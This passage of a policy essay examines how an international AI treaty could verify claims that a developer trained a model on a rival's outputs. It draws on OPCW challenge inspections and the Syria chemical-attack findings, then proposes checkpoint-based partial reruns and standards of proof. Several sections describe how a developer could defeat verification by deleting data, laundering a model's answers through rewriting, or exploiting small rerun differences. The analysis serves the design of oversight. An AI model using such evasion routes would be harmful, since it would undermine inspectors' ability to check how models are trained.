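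The accuser can also ask through the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. If the accuser finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for a further one. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, can then appoint experts to examine the available data. The accuser can then request a special session of the Council, or of all the member states if its doubts remain after 60 days.

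A state can skip these steps and demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory, but it must supply the information behind its suspicion. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other members do not vote against it. Under the AI draft, a single member can stop an inspection.

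The inspected state has a right and an obligation "to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". It can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and propose alternatives to full access. The inspectors report what they found and how well the state co-operated. The Council then considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

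In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested such an inspection. One likely reason is that finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. The procedure may still have deterred some violations, but nobody knows how it would work against a state determined to resist.

In *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019) writes that technical staff establish the facts and member states decide politically what those facts mean. Trapp, who advised on the negotiations and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, notes that the convention is vague about who finally decides whether a state has complied. Some negotiators thought each state would judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. Trapp infers that the Council has this power because the voting rules let it decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. The convention's article on inspections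 also sets no standard of proof.

Chemical inspections are in one way a better guide for AI than nuclear ones. Trapp explains that chemistry seldom lends itself to the strict accounting used for uranium, so chemical inspectors rely more on spot checks and risk assessments. Inspectors looking for copied answers would have to do the same. The OPCW also sends samples to outside laboratories that must regularly pass its proficiency tests. Its central laboratory relabels the real samples and prepares control samples to go with them. An AI inspectorate could likewise test the laboratories that trace model lineage by sending them models of known origin under code names.

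### "Reasonable grounds" in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had to choose a standard of proof for investigating chemical attacks in Syria. In June 2018 its member states voted 82 to 24 to have its staff identify who had used chemical weapons there. The investigation team works to the standard of "reasonable grounds", which it describes as a sufficient and reliable body of information. This standard is common among fact-finding missions and is lower than the one a court would normally apply before holding a state responsible. The team has no power to compel evidence or to make a final finding that a state broke the Chemical Weapons Convention.

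The team's best-known finding concerns Douma, a city near Damascus, where chlorine killed 43 people on 7 April 2018. The OPCW (2023) reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders on residential buildings, and that the gas from one of them caused the deaths. Syria had refused to let the team visit the site, so the team relied on 66 witness statements, data on 70 samples, satellite images, computer models and trials in which experts dropped cylinders.

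Syria denied using chemical weapons and did not recognise the team's authority, according to The Journal (2023), an Irish news site. The Bangkok Post reports that Syria suggested both that rebels and rescue workers had staged the Douma attack by bringing in bodies and filming them, and that a strike had hit a rebel chemical weapons factory. These explanations are hard to combine, since only the second requires a real release of poison. The team pursued the explanations offered by Syria and other states and found no concrete information to support them.

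Syria and Russia had also opposed giving the OPCW the power to assign blame, which Russia argued was a matter for the Security Council. The convention offers some basis for the power, since one aim of an investigation into alleged use, according to Trapp, is to establish the origin of the weapons if possible. Leaving blame to the Security Council would also have meant that nobody assigned it, because Russia had vetoed the renewal of an earlier joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW in November 2017 and had blocked efforts in the Council to order an International Criminal Court investigation, according to The Irish Times' *Syrian air force blamed for deadly chlorine attack in Douma* (2023).

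In its first report, on three attacks in March 2017, the OPCW (2020) found that operations of this kind took place only on orders from the highest levels of the Syrian armed forces, but even under the "reasonable grounds" standard it could not establish the specific chain of command. After that report, the member states voted 87 to 15 in April 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation, a limited penalty based on a finding that might not have satisfied a court.

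Syria's new government, which replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024, gave the team full access for the first time. In January 2026, the OPCW (2026) blamed the former government's air force for a 2016 chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita and again found nothing concrete to support that government's account. This was a different attack, so the finding does not confirm the one on Douma. It suggests, however, that a team can keep the same standard of proof when its access improves and meet it with better evidence.

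### Training records as a defence

An accused state also needs a practical way to clear itself. Under the AI draft, the evidence would already exist for large training runs, because a developer would have to show inspectors all of its code and training data before starting and provide checkpoints on request. If someone later accused the developer of training on stolen answers, its government could point to records that inspectors had seen before the dispute began.

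To check that the records describe the training that actually produced the model, inspectors could rerun parts of it from saved checkpoints, a method called partial re-execution:

1. While the model trains, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and gives the inspectorate hashes of the checkpoints, the code and the data in the order the model sees it.
2. When a dispute arises, the inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
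3. They load the checkpoint from the start of each interval, repeat the training with the declared data and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
4. If the results match, the inspectors search the declared data for the accuser's answers.

The hashes matter because the draft AI agreement gives an accused state 24 hours to open a suspected site, and a developer can delete a file of copied answers in minutes.

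Random checks work well if the hidden data affected many intervals. Suppose a developer divided its training into 1,000 intervals and used undeclared answers in 20 of them. Inspectors who repeated 50 intervals would have about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20. Repeating 150 would raise the chance to about 96 per cent, but would require 15 per cent as much computation as the original training. Inspectors could do better by always repeating the last stage of training, where a few answers matter most. If the accusation concerned stolen weights, they should also repeat the beginning and any interval in which the weights changed unusually fast. A model that started from random numbers improves gradually, but would improve suddenly if someone secretly replaced its weights with stolen ones.

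*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to look for undeclared training. A data centre records what its chips did, and inspectors check the record, partly by rerunning some of the work. The operator then shows that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This could work for a run that occupies thousands of chips for months, but it would not work for distillation with a few thousand examples, which could fit into the ordinary gaps in a data centre's schedule.

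Much of this is not ready, and Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they examined to need years of research. The inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, lists detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an unsolved problem. Even an honest rerun rarely reproduces the weights exactly, so inspectors also have to accept small differences, which a dishonest developer could try to exploit.

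A perfect rerun could also fail to detect distillation. A developer could have its own model rewrite a million of Claude's answers, delete the originals and declare the rewritten text as its training data. The rerun would match, because the developer did train on that text. A treaty would therefore have to make developers record where their AI-written data came from, including which model wrote it and from what prompts. Inspectors could then give some of the prompts to the named model and check whether it produced similar text.

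Testimony from people who worked on the training may be more useful for now than any of these devices. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, although they are unsure how well they would work. The AI draft offers informants protection from retaliation and asylum for their families. A member of the data team could say whether the company had used Claude's answers, which neither the query logs nor a lineage test can show directly. But distillation may involve only a few people, and they may be too loyal or afraid to talk.

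### One dispute decided three ways

Suppose a treaty forbids training on the outputs of models that can plan serious cyberattacks. The treaty makes each state responsible for its companies and gives inspectors a right to visit. Two invented countries, Ardia and Belmar, have joined it. Ardia alleges that a company in Belmar trained its model, Heron, on the outputs of an Ardian model called Kestrel. Every method is applied to the same evidence and the same invented probabilities.

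| Evidence | How much likelier if the accusation is true | Probability of the accusation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million queries to Kestrel through 2,000 false accounts, some linked to the company's staff | Included in the starting estimate | 20% |
| A neutral laboratory's positive lineage test, which catches 80% of copies and flags 5% of unrelated models | 16 times | 80% |
| A refused inspection, where 90% of guilty and 60% of innocent states would refuse because the data centre also does military work | 1.5 times | 86% |

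Belmar replies that the staff used Kestrel to write software and that Heron picked up Kestrel's habits from a public dataset. Belmar names the dataset but provides no record of when the company downloaded it.

Belmar would probably win under the International Court of Justice's standard for the gravest charges. The Court would require fully conclusive evidence, and nobody has ruled out the public dataset. Even after the refusal, there is about one chance in seven that the company is innocent.

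Ardia would win under the rule of prima facie case and rebuttal. Together, the traffic and the test are strong enough to raise a presumption that the company trained on Kestrel's outputs. Belmar has offered an explanation but no evidence for it. Belmar could have avoided this result by producing the download record and letting experts repeat Heron's final training stage at another site, away from the military work.

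An inspectorate that reports only on whether it can verify compliance would leave the main question undecided. It would report that it could not verify how the company had trained Heron, and that Belmar had refused an inspection it was required to accept. The second finding is certain because it does not depend on what the company did, but it would put Belmar in breach of the treaty only for the refusal. If the company is innocent, Belmar can still clear it by admitting the inspectors, though this would be harder after an adverse court ruling.

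If states brought 100 disputes with exactly this evidence, about 86 of the accusations would be true and 14 false on these figures. Each method would make a different mistake in deciding them.

| Method | Who wins | Errors in 100 such disputes |
|---|---|---|
| The Court's standard for grave charges | Belmar | 86 breaches go unpunished |
| Prima facie case and rebuttal | Ardia | 14 innocent states lose |
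| Inspectorate | Ardia on the refusal, neither on the training | No false findings about training, but 86 breaches stay unconfirmed and 14 innocent states stay under suspicion |

The prima facie method does less total harm than the Court's standard (42 against 86) if wrongly condemning a state is three times as harmful as missing a breach, but more (140 against 86) if it is ten times as harmful. The two do equal harm at a ratio of about six. The ratio is probably well below that for a finding that leads to a licence fee, but could be above it for one that leads to broad sanctions.

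The harm caused by an inspectorate's error depends on the consequences the treaty attaches to its report. If Belmar only had to keep Heron off the market until inspectors had checked it, an innocent company would lose some sales. Under a rule like the AI draft's Article VII, Heron's owner might have to switch off a whole data centre because nobody could prove that the model wasn't covertly derived. The report would then have consequences as severe as a conviction's, even though nobody had found the company guilty.

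### Choices for the drafters

A treaty should require more proof as the consequences become more serious. Inspections should require relatively little proof, because a confidential inspection does an innocent developer fairly little harm. Under the threshold formula from decision theory, if missing a breach is nine times as harmful as inspecting an innocent company, an inspection is justified once the probability of a breach reaches 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Based on Ardia's query records, the probability was 20 per cent, so Ardia could have had its inspection before anyone ran a lineage test.

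| Step | What the accuser has to show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | A specific question | The accuser |
| Inspection | Reasonable suspicion, such as records of co-ordinated queries | It goes ahead unless a large majority of uninvolved states object |
| Temporary limits on the model | Reasonable grounds, or an unjustified refusal of an inspection | The treaty's council, on the inspectors' report |
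| Finding of breach, then sanctions | Clear and convincing evidence | Independent experts or judges on the facts, the council on the sanctions |

Military force should not be on this list. Scher and colleagues include it because they believe superintelligence could kill everyone, but that reason hardly applies to a company that copied a rival's answers. Bombing the data centre would also destroy the training records that could show who was right.

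The voting rule matters as much as the standard of proof, because a state with a veto can block a finding however strong the evidence is. The accused state should have no vote on whether to allow an inspection or on what the inspectors found. With only the United States and China on the Council, excluding both from a dispute between them would leave nobody to decide it, so the drafters would have to add other members or give the decision to a standing panel. The two countries might refuse to join on those terms, but they could perhaps accept them for inspections and keep their veto over sanctions.

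The treaty should also specify the legal consequence of refusing to co-operate. Baker and colleagues mention either presuming that the state broke the underlying rule or treating the refusal as a violation in itself. The second option is safer, because the first would find many innocent states in breach when they were protecting military or commercial secrets. Under the second, the council can penalise Belmar for shutting out the inspectors without declaring that the company copied Kestrel, and can increase the penalty the longer the refusal lasts.

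Innocent states would have less reason to refuse inspection if their rivals did not receive what the inspectors saw. The AI draft requires inspectors to protect sensitive information, but it also requires the technical staff to pass everything they receive, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Developers in each country would reasonably fear that their training methods would reach competitors in the other. A treaty on model derivation should let the staff pass on only their conclusions and error rates.

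An agreement should impose a duty to keep training records before it adopts any rule that makes the accused prove its innocence. It would be better to apply the duty to any model with certain dangerous abilities or a large number of users than to base it on the size of the training run, since distillation can take so little computing. The duty should cover records of the model's last training stages, however small. A developer that had kept these records could answer an accusation within weeks. A tribunal could fairly draw an adverse inference if the developer had destroyed them in breach of the duty, but it should not draw one against a small company outside the duty for lacking records.

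Easy inspections would also tempt states to harass their rivals. The AI draft allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country, which limits the harassment but lets a hostile state use up the quota on pointless visits before another state brings a serious complaint. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its council to make an abusive accuser help pay for the inspection. A treaty on AI could also require an accuser, before the inspectors leave for the site, to deposit its query logs and a list of every model it tested.
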